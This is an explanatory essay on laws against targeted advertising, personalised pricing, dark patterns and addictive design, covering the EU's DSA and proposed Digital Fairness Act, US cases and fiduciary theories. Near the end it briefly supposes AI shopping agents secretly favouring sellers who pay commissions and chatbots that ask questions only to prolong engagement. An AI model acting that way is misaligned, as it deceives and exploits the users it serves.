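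Maryland has the best-known American tax on digital advertising. Its legislature overrode the governor's veto in 2021 to tax revenue from digital ads in the state, at rates from 2.5 per cent for companies with global revenues of at least $100 million to 10 per cent for those above $15 billion. The tax covers search ads, banners and similar formats, whether or not the seller used a profile. It may therefore push a platform slightly towards subscriptions, but it gives no reason to prefer contextual ads to targeted ones. In 2024 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson proposed a much stronger incentive, a 50 per cent tax on digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year.

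Platforms may also pass the cost on, as Google does by adding surcharges to advertisers' bills for similar taxes in Britain and Austria. Maryland forbade companies to show the tax as a separate line on customers' bills, but in August 2025 a federal appeals court held that the ban violated the companies' freedom of speech. Companies have also challenged the tax itself under a federal statute that stops states from taxing online commerce more heavily than offline commerce.

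### The EU's bans for children and sensitive data

The European Union has banned two kinds of targeted advertising and allowed the rest. Article 26(3) of the DSA forbids online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Article 28(2) forbids ads based on profiling that uses a person's data when the platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor. Users can't waive either ban by consenting to the ads. Both bans have applied generally since February 2024, though small companies are exempt.

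The first ban is hard to apply to predictions, because a model doesn't need to label anyone. It may link watching certain videos to clicking on ads for glucose monitors, without recording that any viewer has diabetes. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the Court of Justice held that records of visits to websites on sensitive subjects can themselves be sensitive data. That covers some inferences, but it is unclear whether it covers behaviour that is only statistically linked to an illness. The final text is less firm than a draft of January 2022, which would have banned techniques that "process, reveal or infer" such data or the data of minors for advertising, according to Bird & Bird's *DSA*.

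The second ban applies only when a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor. If a girl gives a birth date that makes her 15, the platform knows she is a minor. If she claims to be 19 but follows her school's accounts and posts about her exams, its software may estimate that she is probably under 18. The DSA doesn't say how probable this must be to count as reasonable certainty, and it doesn't require platforms to process extra personal data to find out a user's age. This avoids giving every platform a reason to inspect passports, but it also means that a platform can benefit from not checking. Maryland's "should have known" standard removes that excuse, but it encourages companies to check everyone's age.

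### Article 12 of the Digital Fairness Act

The DSA's bans cover online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. They don't cover a shop's own website, a news site or most single-player games, so a 15-year-old who is protected on TikTok may still see profiled ads elsewhere on the same phone. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, published by the Brussels think tank CERRE in February 2026, recommends extending the ban on profiling minors to all online traders, with the same test of reasonable certainty that the user is a minor.

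Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would do this, and would also extend the ban on using sensitive data. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that traders would not have to process additional data to work out who is a minor. Any breach would automatically count as an unfair commercial practice, and in large cross-border cases the Commission itself could impose fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover.

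The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment also included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 leaves this out. The omission is surprising because, when the Commission consulted on the law in 2025, it gave the example of ads that exploit personal problems, financial difficulties or negative mental states, as Lewis Silkin (2025) reported. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) still cites a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

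Two categories that the news site netzpolitik.org found in an advertising data marketplace illustrate the gap. One was gambling addiction, which is probably health data, so Article 12 would stop traders from using it. The other was "Moms who shop like crazy", which lets advertisers target women for their lack of restraint. Article 12 would not stop traders from using this category, because compulsive shopping without a diagnosis fits none of the special categories and the women are adults.

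A regulator could still challenge such a campaign under the DFA's general ban on unfair practices. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that Article 5(3) recognises vulnerability arising from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But those circumstances must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, and a tired parent shopping at midnight would have difficulty meeting that test. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) describes vulnerability as something that comes and goes with exhaustion, loneliness or money worries, while companies watch for it and adapt.

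A good reason for caution is that a trader can't avoid targeting people in distress without first working out who they are. This is less of a problem when the trader has already selected people by their weakness, and a ban limited to such cases would have needed no new data.

In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, Meineck (2026) proposes abandoning these distinctions and banning all tracking and profiling for advertising. He points out that a company can advertise sports gear in a fitness app without knowing anything about the user. His colleague Dachwitz hopes for a separate "Digital Advertising Act". The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the DFA.

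### Personalised prices

Companies can also use predictions to set prices, by estimating the most that each customer would pay. The effect on customers varies. Suppose a drill costs the shop €30, and one shopper would pay up to €90 for it and another up to €50. If the shop has to set a single price, it makes the most profit at €90, and the second shopper goes without. If it can predict what each would pay, it charges them €90 and €50, and both get a drill. But if the second shopper would pay up to €70, the most profitable single price is €70, and both shoppers buy at that price. Personalised pricing then costs the first shopper €20 more, while the second still pays €70.

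Article 13 of the DFA would ban personalised pricing based on profiling only where it is "reasonably likely to cause harm" and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Meineck objects that companies could still charge people more because they seem well off. That is the easiest kind of personalised pricing to defend, since it can pay for lower prices for others. But willingness to pay also rises with desperation, which is more troubling. A pricing model could learn to charge more to people who look for a locksmith at two in the morning without classing anyone as vulnerable, and the trader could then say it didn't know they were.

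New York relies on disclosure. Since November 2025, most businesses there that set a price using an algorithm and a customer's personal data must display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Violations can cost up to $1,000 each. Insurers and many financial firms are exempt, as are ride-hailing fares that use location only to work out the trip's distance and duration. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, argued that the law compelled speech, but a federal judge dismissed its case in October 2025.

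EU law already requires online traders to say when they have personalised a price by automated means. Such a notice may embarrass a company into charging everyone the same. But it doesn't show the customer whether she is paying more or less than others, so she can't tell from it whether to shop elsewhere. Bills introduced in California and Colorado in 2025 would have banned some of these personalised prices.

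### Contextual advertising influences people too

Critics of a ban point out that advertisers persuaded people long before they could profile them. A lender can place ads beside articles about coping with debt and reach worried people without any personal data. If the harm lies in exploiting their worry, a ban on profiling would not prevent it.

Supporters can concede this and still see a large difference. The contextual ad reaches the debtor while she reads about debt, but it doesn't follow her into a recipe app that evening. Reporters and regulators can open the same page and see roughly what she saw. In the example of drills and garden furniture, the platform without profiles gained nothing when two visitors' preferences grew stronger in opposite directions.

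However, that platform would still gain if both visitors moved towards drills, or if they stayed longer and saw more ads. Wyden's sledgehammer would therefore solve only part of the problem. In *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger blame manipulative and addictive design on business models that depend on engagement, and a video app funded by contextual ads has such a model. A ban on targeting would weaken the incentive to make individuals predictable, but it would do little about the incentive to keep them watching. It might even strengthen that incentive if each ad earned less and the platform showed more ads to compensate.

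### Steering without selling predictions

A platform can also profit from influence without selling a prediction or an ad. Rijo (2026), in *58% of finfluencer posts give weak risk warnings, Finance Watch finds*, reports on a study of bank and broker apps in four EU countries that found 40 cases of firms steering users towards the products the firms preferred. A marketplace can rank its own brand of drill first, and a personal AI agent could favour plumbers who pay its maker a commission. A ban on the trade might encourage this, because a company that can't sell access to likely buyers can start selling to those buyers itself.

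One answer is that such a company is limited by what it sells, whereas an advertising market offers the same influence to anyone who pays, including lenders, casinos and political campaigns. This is a fair point about a bank, but less convincing about Amazon, which sells almost everything. Competition law can address part of the remaining problem. The Digital Markets Act already forbids gatekeepers from unfairly ranking their own products above rivals', though it covers only the largest platforms and doesn't stop them from nudging people to buy more overall.

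Supporters could instead extend the ban to any use of predictions to influence customers. But the ban would then also cover a bookshop that recommends a second novel to someone who enjoyed the first, and legislators would have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. Banning only the trade appeals to supporters partly because it seems to avoid that decision.

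## The view that the law should forbid manipulative and addictive design

People who want to forbid manipulative design accept that someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable, and point out that consumer law has long done this. A shopkeeper may praise a drill as much as he likes, but he may not tell a customer that it is the last one when he has forty in the back room. Supporters want similar rules for online platforms. Companies could still collect data within the limits of the GDPR and sell advertising, but they could not use interfaces that trick people or wear them down.

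Their best argument is that a regulator can see a design. An inspector who suspects that the drill shop's countdown is fake can reload the page and see whether it restarts at ten minutes. She can count the clicks it takes to join a service and to leave it. She doesn't have to know what the designer intended or examine the model that picked the advertisement. If she doubts that a design affects anyone, researchers can randomly assign people to see the same offer with or without it and compare how many accept, as experimenters have done with several dark patterns.

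The same designs also recur across services, so legislators can list them. AK Europa's *Why the Digital Fairness Act needs to tackle addictive design* describes a study for the Austrian Chamber of Labour that classified the addictive features of TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube. With a list, companies know in advance what they can't do, and a regulator only has to show that a company did it. Under a general standard such as "unfair", the regulator also has to prove that the design was bad enough to violate the standard.

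### The average consumer and material distortion

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already contains both a list of banned practices and a general standard. It covers all traders who deal with consumers, online and offline, and the European Commission describes it as a "general safety net". An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon, so the drill shop's fake countdown is already illegal.

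If a practice is not in the annex, a regulator can ask whether it is misleading or aggressive. Aggressive practices include *undue influence*, which means using a position of power over a consumer to put pressure on her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. If the practice is neither misleading nor aggressive, the regulator can apply the general test in Article 5. A practice fails this test if it falls short of *professional diligence*, roughly the care and honesty people can reasonably expect from a trader in that field, and is also likely to *materially distort* the average consumer's economic behaviour.

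A practice materially distorts a consumer's behaviour if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision and thereby causes her to take a "transactional decision" that she wouldn't otherwise have taken. Suppose the drill shop offers a €15 warranty, prints "no thanks" in pale grey, and asks again on each of the next three pages. A regulator would argue that some customers missed the grey link or gave in, and so bought a warranty they would have declined on a plain page. The regulator wouldn't have to find one of those customers, because a likely effect is enough.

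The law defines the average consumer as someone "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Such a person might well spot the grey link, and a trader can use this to defend designs that mostly catch people who are tired or in a hurry. In a 2024 case about an Italian bank, Compass Banca, the Court of Justice kept the definition but accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions. The directive also lets regulators judge a practice by its effect on a vulnerable group, such as children. Some legislators doubt that the categories of average and vulnerable consumer still make sense online. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose told a parliamentary committee that most people can be deceived online and that everyone is at risk.

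The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is harder to apply to addictive design than to manipulative selling, because someone who watches free videos until two in the morning hasn't bought anything. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance, continuing to use a service is itself a transactional decision, but the guidance doesn't bind courts. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that the directive already forbids interfaces that use data and behavioural traits to make people stay longer, either as undue influence or under Article 5. In March 2024, Italy's competition authority fined TikTok €10 million, partly because it found that the app's recommender system unduly influenced users to keep using it. But the main complaint was about dangerous videos that reached minors, so the case doesn't show that infinite scroll is unlawful by itself.

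### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

Article 25 of the DSA forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It doesn't mention purchases, so it could in principle cover a much wider range of designs than the directive does.

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) bans manipulative design on online platforms, but it excludes practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR. A misleading subscription page falls under the directive, and a misleading cookie banner under the GDPR. This leaves Article 25 to cover designs that involve neither trade nor personal data, such as a confusing form for reporting illegal posts. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA,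 including a breach of Article 25 over its blue checkmark. The checkmark looked like proof of identity, although anyone could buy it without X meaningfully checking who they were.

The exclusion affects who enforces the law. The Commission can fine the largest platforms up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover under the DSA, while national authorities enforce the directive, usually with fewer staff and smaller fines. The manipulative designs that cost people most money are therefore often a matter for the weaker enforcer. Like the DSA's bans on targeted advertising, Article 25 also applies only to online platforms. (The Commission is pursuing TikTok's infinite scroll and autoplay under a different part of the DSA, its duty to assess and reduce risks.)

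Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the Commission during its 2025 consultation that existing EU law already deals with these harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* grants that this argument has "surface appeal", since Article 25 prohibits manipulative interfaces. The companies are probably right that EU law already prohibits most of these tricks, but it is much less clear that anyone can enforce the prohibitions quickly against a company that operates in 27 countries.

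### The FTC and Amazon Prime

The United States has no general federal law on dark patterns. Its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An act is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choice. It is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and the benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

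The FTC also enforces the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, which covers subscriptions that renew automatically. A seller must clearly disclose the terms before taking a customer's billing details, get her express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC can seek civil penalties for a first breach of this statute, which it generally can't do under Section 5 alone.

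The FTC used both laws against Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people in its Prime subscription without their consent. Shoppers at the checkout saw a prominent button that offered free delivery and also signed them up for Prime, while the option to buy without subscribing was harder to find. To cancel, a subscriber had to go through four pages, click six times and choose among fifteen options. Amazon's staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

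A week before the trial in September 2025, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the 2010 statute by taking billing details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Amazon settled a few days into the trial without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Some customers automatically received up to $51. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel as easily as they had joined.

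This case supports the argument that regulators can judge a design by looking at it, since anyone could count the six clicks. But the FTC also used internal messages in which employees discussed customers who had subscribed without meaning to, which made it much harder for Amazon to call the confusion an accident. The case took more than two years, and the payment came to about a day and a half of Amazon's 2024 revenue. The EU got Amazon to simplify cancellation sooner. In July 2022, after complaints from consumer groups, Amazon agreed with the Commission and national authorities to let people in the EU cancel Prime in two clicks, and it paid no fine.

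The FTC would find it harder to use Section 5 against addictive design. The injury in the Prime case was money, which is easy to add up. If someone loses two hours to a feed, the FTC would have to show that the loss was substantial and that she couldn't reasonably have avoided it, and the platform would reply that she could have closed the app.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would ban

The Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state instead of through 27 national laws. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but that the new ban would apply to every trader with an online interface. A shop's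 own website and a game would therefore fall under the same rule as a marketplace.

*Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš, 2026) reports that the proposed blacklist has 62 items, ten of them new entries on dark patterns. These include creating a false impression of scarcity, presenting refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. The Next Web (2026) also lists pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at EDRi, mentions fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. She welcomes the list, even though existing law often forbids these tricks already. In her view, making regulators prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time has not protected people well.

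On the drill shop's page, the false countdown would remain illegal. Asking three more times about the warranty would probably count as a listed practice, so a regulator would no longer have to argue about the average consumer. The status of the pale grey link would be less certain. It might fall under the entry on highlighted options, or she might have to use Article 10's general ban and argue that the link manipulates people. The proposal defines dark patterns as interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers, so courts would still have to settle most of the old disputes about manipulation.

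Other articles deal with particular ways of making money. Traders would have to show the real-money price of anything they sell in a game's own currency. They would have to disclose the odds for loot boxes, which are paid packages with unknown contents, and let every player switch them off. They could not sell loot boxes to minors or let minors pay to win. A free trial could no longer turn into a paid plan unless the customer actively agreed. Customers would also get reminders before renewals and be able to cancel online in a few clicks. The cancellation rule would give every subscriber in the EU roughly what Amazon's customers got by negotiation.

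The Commission could add dark patterns to the blacklist by a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts without a new law, though Parliament or the Council can object. Until now only the legislature could change the list. This power would let the Commission respond to new dark patterns within months instead of years. However, the EU treaties allow legislators to delegate only "non-essential" elements of a law, and a company whose design the Commission had banned would have good reason to argue that a prohibition is essential.

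Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but find it too narrow, because it covers only digital practices. They want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, including the parts on unfair practices in shops and doorstep selling. They also call the law's title a misnomer, because the law would govern offline practices too, and would prefer "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation". A furniture shop that reads "digital" in the title could easily conclude that the law does not apply to it.

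### Fines and timing

Turning the directive into a regulation would also let the Commission enforce it, because the Commission can act only on rules that apply directly. The Commission would handle infringements with a "Union dimension", which the current cooperation rules define as those that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states with at least two-thirds of the EU's population between them. The maximum fine in such cases would be 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

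National authorities would continue to handle smaller cases. In cross-border cases, each country would have to set its maximum fine at no less than 4 per cent of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million where there are no turnover figures. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine.

The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, which cannot happen until Parliament and the member states agree on a text. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls 12 months short for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces "across the entire B2C internet", meaning everything businesses offer consumers online. BEUC supports the proposal in *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers* (2026) and expects it to set clearer limits.

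### Addictive features and the off switch

Legislators find it easier to ban a fake countdown than an endless feed, because many people like the feed and the countdown is a lie. The DFA therefore treats addictive design separately, in Article 17, which covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so. Examples are autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks, misleading push notifications and certain interactions with AI. A *streak* counts how many days in a row someone has used an app and resets to zero if they miss one. The Commission could add features by delegated act.

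The words "reasonably foreseen" mean that a regulator wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the company meant to keep users hooked. This helps when software learns by itself which notifications bring people back. The proposal would also write into law that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would remove the objection that someone who scrolls without paying has made no economic choice.

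Adults would get a way to switch these features off, but companies could leave them on by default. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered making companies switch them off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. She finds this hard to accept, and cites the Commission's own consultation, in which 58 per cent of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. The figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants, since these respondents chose to take part and already wanted action. Katarina Barley, a German Social Democrat MEP, also wants the features off by default, and says it isn't enough to shift the responsibility onto users.

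Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the choice on the day the proposal came out. According to Ströbele Romero, Virkkunen accepted that addictive design can harm adults too, but said many of them like the features, for instance when a streak helps them exercise or learn a language. The switch would have to be "very visible". Kim van Sparrentak, who will negotiate the law for the Greens in Parliament, expects the switch to become another "stupid cookie banner" that people have to click through whenever they open an app.

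Virkkunen is right that people want different things from the same feature, which is also the best argument for individual control over data. Her critics tend to overlook that an off switch also lets people turn off autoplay on a Sunday morning, when they are thinking clearly, and so protect themselves late on Monday night, when they aren't. This works only if they find the switch and the app doesn't keep prompting them to turn autoplay back on. Article 29 of the proposal forbids interface designs that undermine compliance with the new rules, and the blacklist covers repeated attempts to change people's minds, so a regulator could act against both problems. Neither provision helps people who never think about their settings, who probably scroll the most.

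Albert and colleagues, who study platform regulation, wanted the DFA to blacklist unacceptable addictive practices as well as deceptive ones. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether some features covered by Article 17 might already be unlawful as manipulation under Article 10. A platform might argue that its off switch makes them lawful. The proposal would be clearer if it stated that an off switch is no defence.

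The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American technology think tank, rejects the category of addictive design. Patrick Grady, its head of European technology policy, says that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also cover books and television.

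Grady's point about the diagnosis is correct, although the World Health Organization does recognise gaming and gambling disorders. But consumer law has never required an illness, and Amazon's customers got refunds without a diagnosis. His objection to the word "excessive" is harder to answer, because the word needs a standard. That standard could be the user's own intention, so that use is excessive if she stays much longer than she meant to. A novel can also keep a reader longer than she meant to stay. Supporters could reply that a novel has a last page, and that its author can't test twenty versions of each chapter on the reader to see which one keeps her up.

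### How the KIDS Act treats the same features

The Commission had proposed a stricter rule for children two months earlier, in the EU KIDS Act of September 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create binding duties.

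Both proposals address features such as endless scrolling and autoplay, but the KIDS Act would ban them for children, while the DFA would let adults switch them off. Exactly which features the definition covers therefore matters more for children. If a regulator wrongly decides that a harmless feature encourages compulsive use, an adult only gets an extra setting she can ignore, but a child loses the feature even if she and her parents want it. For example, a 15-year-old who uses a streak to keep up her Spanish would lose it if the ban covered her language app.

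A company also has to know which users are children before it can apply the ban, whereas it can offer every user a switch without asking anyone's age. The DFA leaves age checks to the KIDS Act. EDRi objects that rules only for minors will spread age verification to more services. It would prefer that practices that harm everyone be banned for all users, with extra protection for children where they need it.

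Platforms already have duties towards children under Article 28 of the DSA, which requires "a high level of privacy, safety, and security of minors". In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what this means, including private accounts by default and changes to recommender systems. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the Commission chose to write a separate regulation instead of revising the existing laws, which adds to an already dense set of rules. A company that makes an app for teenagers might eventually have to follow all three laws when designing a single notification.

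### AI agents that buy

Most design rules are written for people looking at a screen, so a ban on misleading buttons doesn't protect someone whose AI agent books a plumber for them. Articles 26 and 27 of the DFA are an early attempt to deal with this. They cover software that can decide and act with legal effect without human intervention. Dolejš reports that, in the law firm Bristows' view, this could include simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules. The software stays covered even if its user approves every purchase.

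A company offering such an agent would have to make the user actively choose, at first use, how much the agent may do alone. She could choose to confirm every contract, only some kinds (such as those above a certain price), or none, and she could change her choice at any time. Whenever the agent asked for approval, it would have to show her basic information such as the price and the seller's identity.

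If she lets the agent spend up to €200 without asking, and it hires a plumber for €180 to fix her boiler, she may never learn that another plumber would have charged €140, or that the one it chose pays the agent's maker a commission. Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, sees the proposal's duty of disclosure as a way to stop agents from becoming "double agents". The duty will help people who read the disclosure. But people use an agent largely to avoid that kind of reading, and the more they let it do without asking, the fewer chances they have to notice a bad choice.

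### The Los Angeles verdict

American plaintiffs have instead challenged the same features by suing for damages under ordinary negligence law, which requires anyone who makes something for the public to design it with reasonable care and to warn of dangers they know about. They allege that the defect lies in the app's design, including its endless feed, autoplay and notifications, rather than in any particular post or video.

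The first such case to reach a verdict against Meta and YouTube was brought by a 20-year-old Californian woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the apps had contributed to her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their services and had failed to warn of the risks, and that this was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $6 million, half as compensation and half as punishment, with Meta to pay 70 per cent. The verdict is now on appeal, where the companies' free speech and Section 230 defences will be important.

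The award is tiny for companies of this size. The verdict matters because the court had chosen the case as a test for a much larger group of similar claims, and because the jury accepted that an app's design can be defective in roughly the way a car's can. Negligence law also covers features that no legislator has thought to list.

Lawsuits lack much of what makes a blacklist attractive, though. A regulator with a blacklist doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed, while K.G.M.'s lawyers had to persuade a jury that the apps, and not only the other difficulties in her life, had made her ill. Another jury could reach the opposite verdict about the same feed and a different teenager. Meta also can't learn from a verdict what a safe feed would look like. The jury in K.G.M.'s case found the whole combination of features negligent, but didn't decide whether removing autoplay would have been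 enough.

### Meta's settlement with the states

State attorneys general can ask for design changes directly. In October 2023 more than 40 American states sued Meta, most of them in one joint federal case, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to keep young people using them compulsively and had misled the public about the dangers. The joint complaint named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, visible "like" counts, filters that alter people's faces, and posts that disappear after a day. Most of the states relied on their own consumer protection laws, many of which resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act.

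In August 2026 Meta settled with the states for about $17 billion, roughly a month of its 2025 revenue, and agreed to change the design of its services. The amount is nearly seven times what Amazon paid over Prime, even though the Meta case was about attention, where the harm is much harder to measure than a subscription fee.

Supporters of design rules can fairly cite this as evidence that authorities can negotiate over specific features without first deciding what a recommender system should optimise for. But the terms bind only Meta, and a teenager who finds Instagram less absorbing can move to a competitor that isn't bound by them. Meta therefore has a reason to want the same rules for everyone, while the competitor has a reason to oppose them.

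### Designs that differ from user to user

An inspector can judge a design by looking at it only if she sees what users see. The drill shop could show its false countdown only to people who have visited three times without buying, so an inspector on her first visit would find an honest page. She could instead create test accounts that behave like hesitant shoppers, or order the shop to hand over the rules that decide who sees what. Both take more work than reloading a page, but the countdown is illegal whoever sees it.

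Recommender systems are a harder case because often nothing on the screen is objectionable. Suppose a user switches off autoplay and endless scrolling, so her app shows ten videos at a time with a button for more. If the software has learned which ten will make her press the button, she may stay as long as before. A regulator can't add well-chosen videos to a list of banned designs, as it could with a misleading button label.

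Chatbots combine both difficulties. Each user has a different conversation, and whether a reply is friendly or manipulative can depend on what the user said an hour earlier. Article 17 mentions certain AI interactions, so the Commission has seen the problem. But an inspector who reads one chat can't tell whether the assistant asks a follow-up question because it is useful or because such questions keep people talking. She would have to compare many conversations and measure how long people stay when the assistant asks such questions and when it doesn't.

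## The view that platforms should answer for the effects of their systems

Suppose a woman who has started to diet too strictly opens a video app and sees one cheerful meal diary after another, all of them legal. She agreed to personalised recommendations, no advertiser has bought a prediction about her, and she has switched off autoplay and endless scrolling. Three months later she is eating much less. The app may have followed every rule on consent, advertising and interface design. If it harmed her, it did so by repeatedly recommending those videos.

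Some lawyers and regulators therefore want to base the law on what happens to users. One model is environmental law, where a regulator can limit how much mercury a factory discharges into a river without telling the factory which filter to install, and the limit still applies when the factory changes its process. If legislators ban autoplay and a platform replaces it with better-timed notifications, they have to amend the ban, whereas a duty not to make people use the app compulsively would already cover the change.

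The platform is also best placed to find out what its systems do. It can see how often people open the app at night, it constantly tests new versions on them, and it can change its ranking in an afternoon. A regulator learns about most of this late, if at all. In February 2026, Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said that the DSA makes platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

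The comparison with mercury is limited, because mercury is bad for everyone and chemists can measure it. The same meal diary may help one viewer cook and push another towards an eating disorder. Any duty on platforms to answer for effects has to define which effects count, and someone has to show that the platform caused them.

### Information fiduciaries

A *fiduciary* is someone the law requires to act in another person's interest, such as a lawyer, a doctor or a trustee. Clients tell their lawyer things that could ruin them, and they usually can't judge her advice, so the law forbids her to use what she learns against them. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that people depend on online platforms in a similar way. A platform knows far more about its users than they know about it, and it invites them to trust it. Balkin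 wants the law to treat such companies as *information fiduciaries*.

He had a constitutional reason for choosing this model. American companies often argue that using data is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment. But hardly anyone thinks a doctor has a free speech right to sell her patients' secrets. If platforms have a similar relationship with their users, legislators can restrict what they do with users' data too.

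The duties Balkin proposes for platforms are lighter than a doctor's. A platform could still make money from data and show advertisements, and it wouldn't have to look after its users' health. It would mainly have to avoid deceiving or manipulating the people who trusted it. In *The Atlantic* in 2016, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard gave the example of a navigation app that calls a route "the best" because it passes a pancake restaurant whose owner has paid the app's maker. They suggested that companies could accept fiduciary duties voluntarily in exchange for exemption from many state privacy laws.

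Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, two American privacy scholars, want a broader duty. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), they propose forbidding companies to process data or design tools in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. The duty would not depend on platforms resembling doctors. They accept that "best interests" is too vague on its own, so they would add more specific rules for activities such as personalisation.

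### A notification at half past eleven

Suppose a video app lets people set a bedtime, after which it reminds them to stop watching. A woman sets hers to 11 p.m. The app's software tries sending notifications at different times, and learns that people who have set a bedtime often return to the app when notified half an hour after it. It starts to notify her at 11.30 p.m. that a cook she follows has posted a new video. This is true, and she agreed to receive notifications.

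A duty of loyalty would forbid this. She entered her bedtime because she wanted help stopping, and the app used that information to bring her back for the company's profit. The app could still send her the same message the next morning. Richards and Hartzog's version clearly covers the case, because the timing benefits the company at the expense of her sleep. Balkin's version probably covers it too, but the company could argue that an honest message about a video isn't manipulation in the way a paid-for "best route" is.

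The answer also depends on how legislators word the duty. The Data Care Act, which the Democratic senator Brian Schatz first introduced in 2018 but Congress has not passed, would impose a duty of loyalty. A company would break it by using someone's data to benefit itself to that person's detriment, if the use would also either result in foreseeable and material physical or financial harm or be unexpected and highly offensive to a reasonable user. Forty minutes of lost sleep is probably not a material physical harm. The woman's lawyers would do better to argue that reasonable users would be outraged to learn how the app had used their bedtimes.

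Her lawyers would also have to show that the notification changed what she did. If she was lying awake and would have opened the app at 11.30 anyway, the notification did her no harm.

### Khan and Pozen's objection

Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticised Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They pointed out that Facebook was incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If shareholders profit when users scroll for longer, but users would be better off scrolling less, the directors can't be loyal to both. A doctor in her own practice doesn't face this conflict, because she has no shareholders whose interests she must weigh against her patients'.

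Khan and Pozen also objected that the duty would leave platforms' business model unchanged. Doctors sometimes have conflicts of interest, for instance when they own the laboratory that runs their patients' tests, but the law can treat these as exceptions. For a platform that depends on targeted advertising, the conflict comes from its main source of income. Balkin would let it keep that income and ask it to behave better. Khan and Pozen feared that legislators who adopted his proposal would feel they had dealt with the problem and lose interest in breaking up dominant firms or banning some kinds of advertising.

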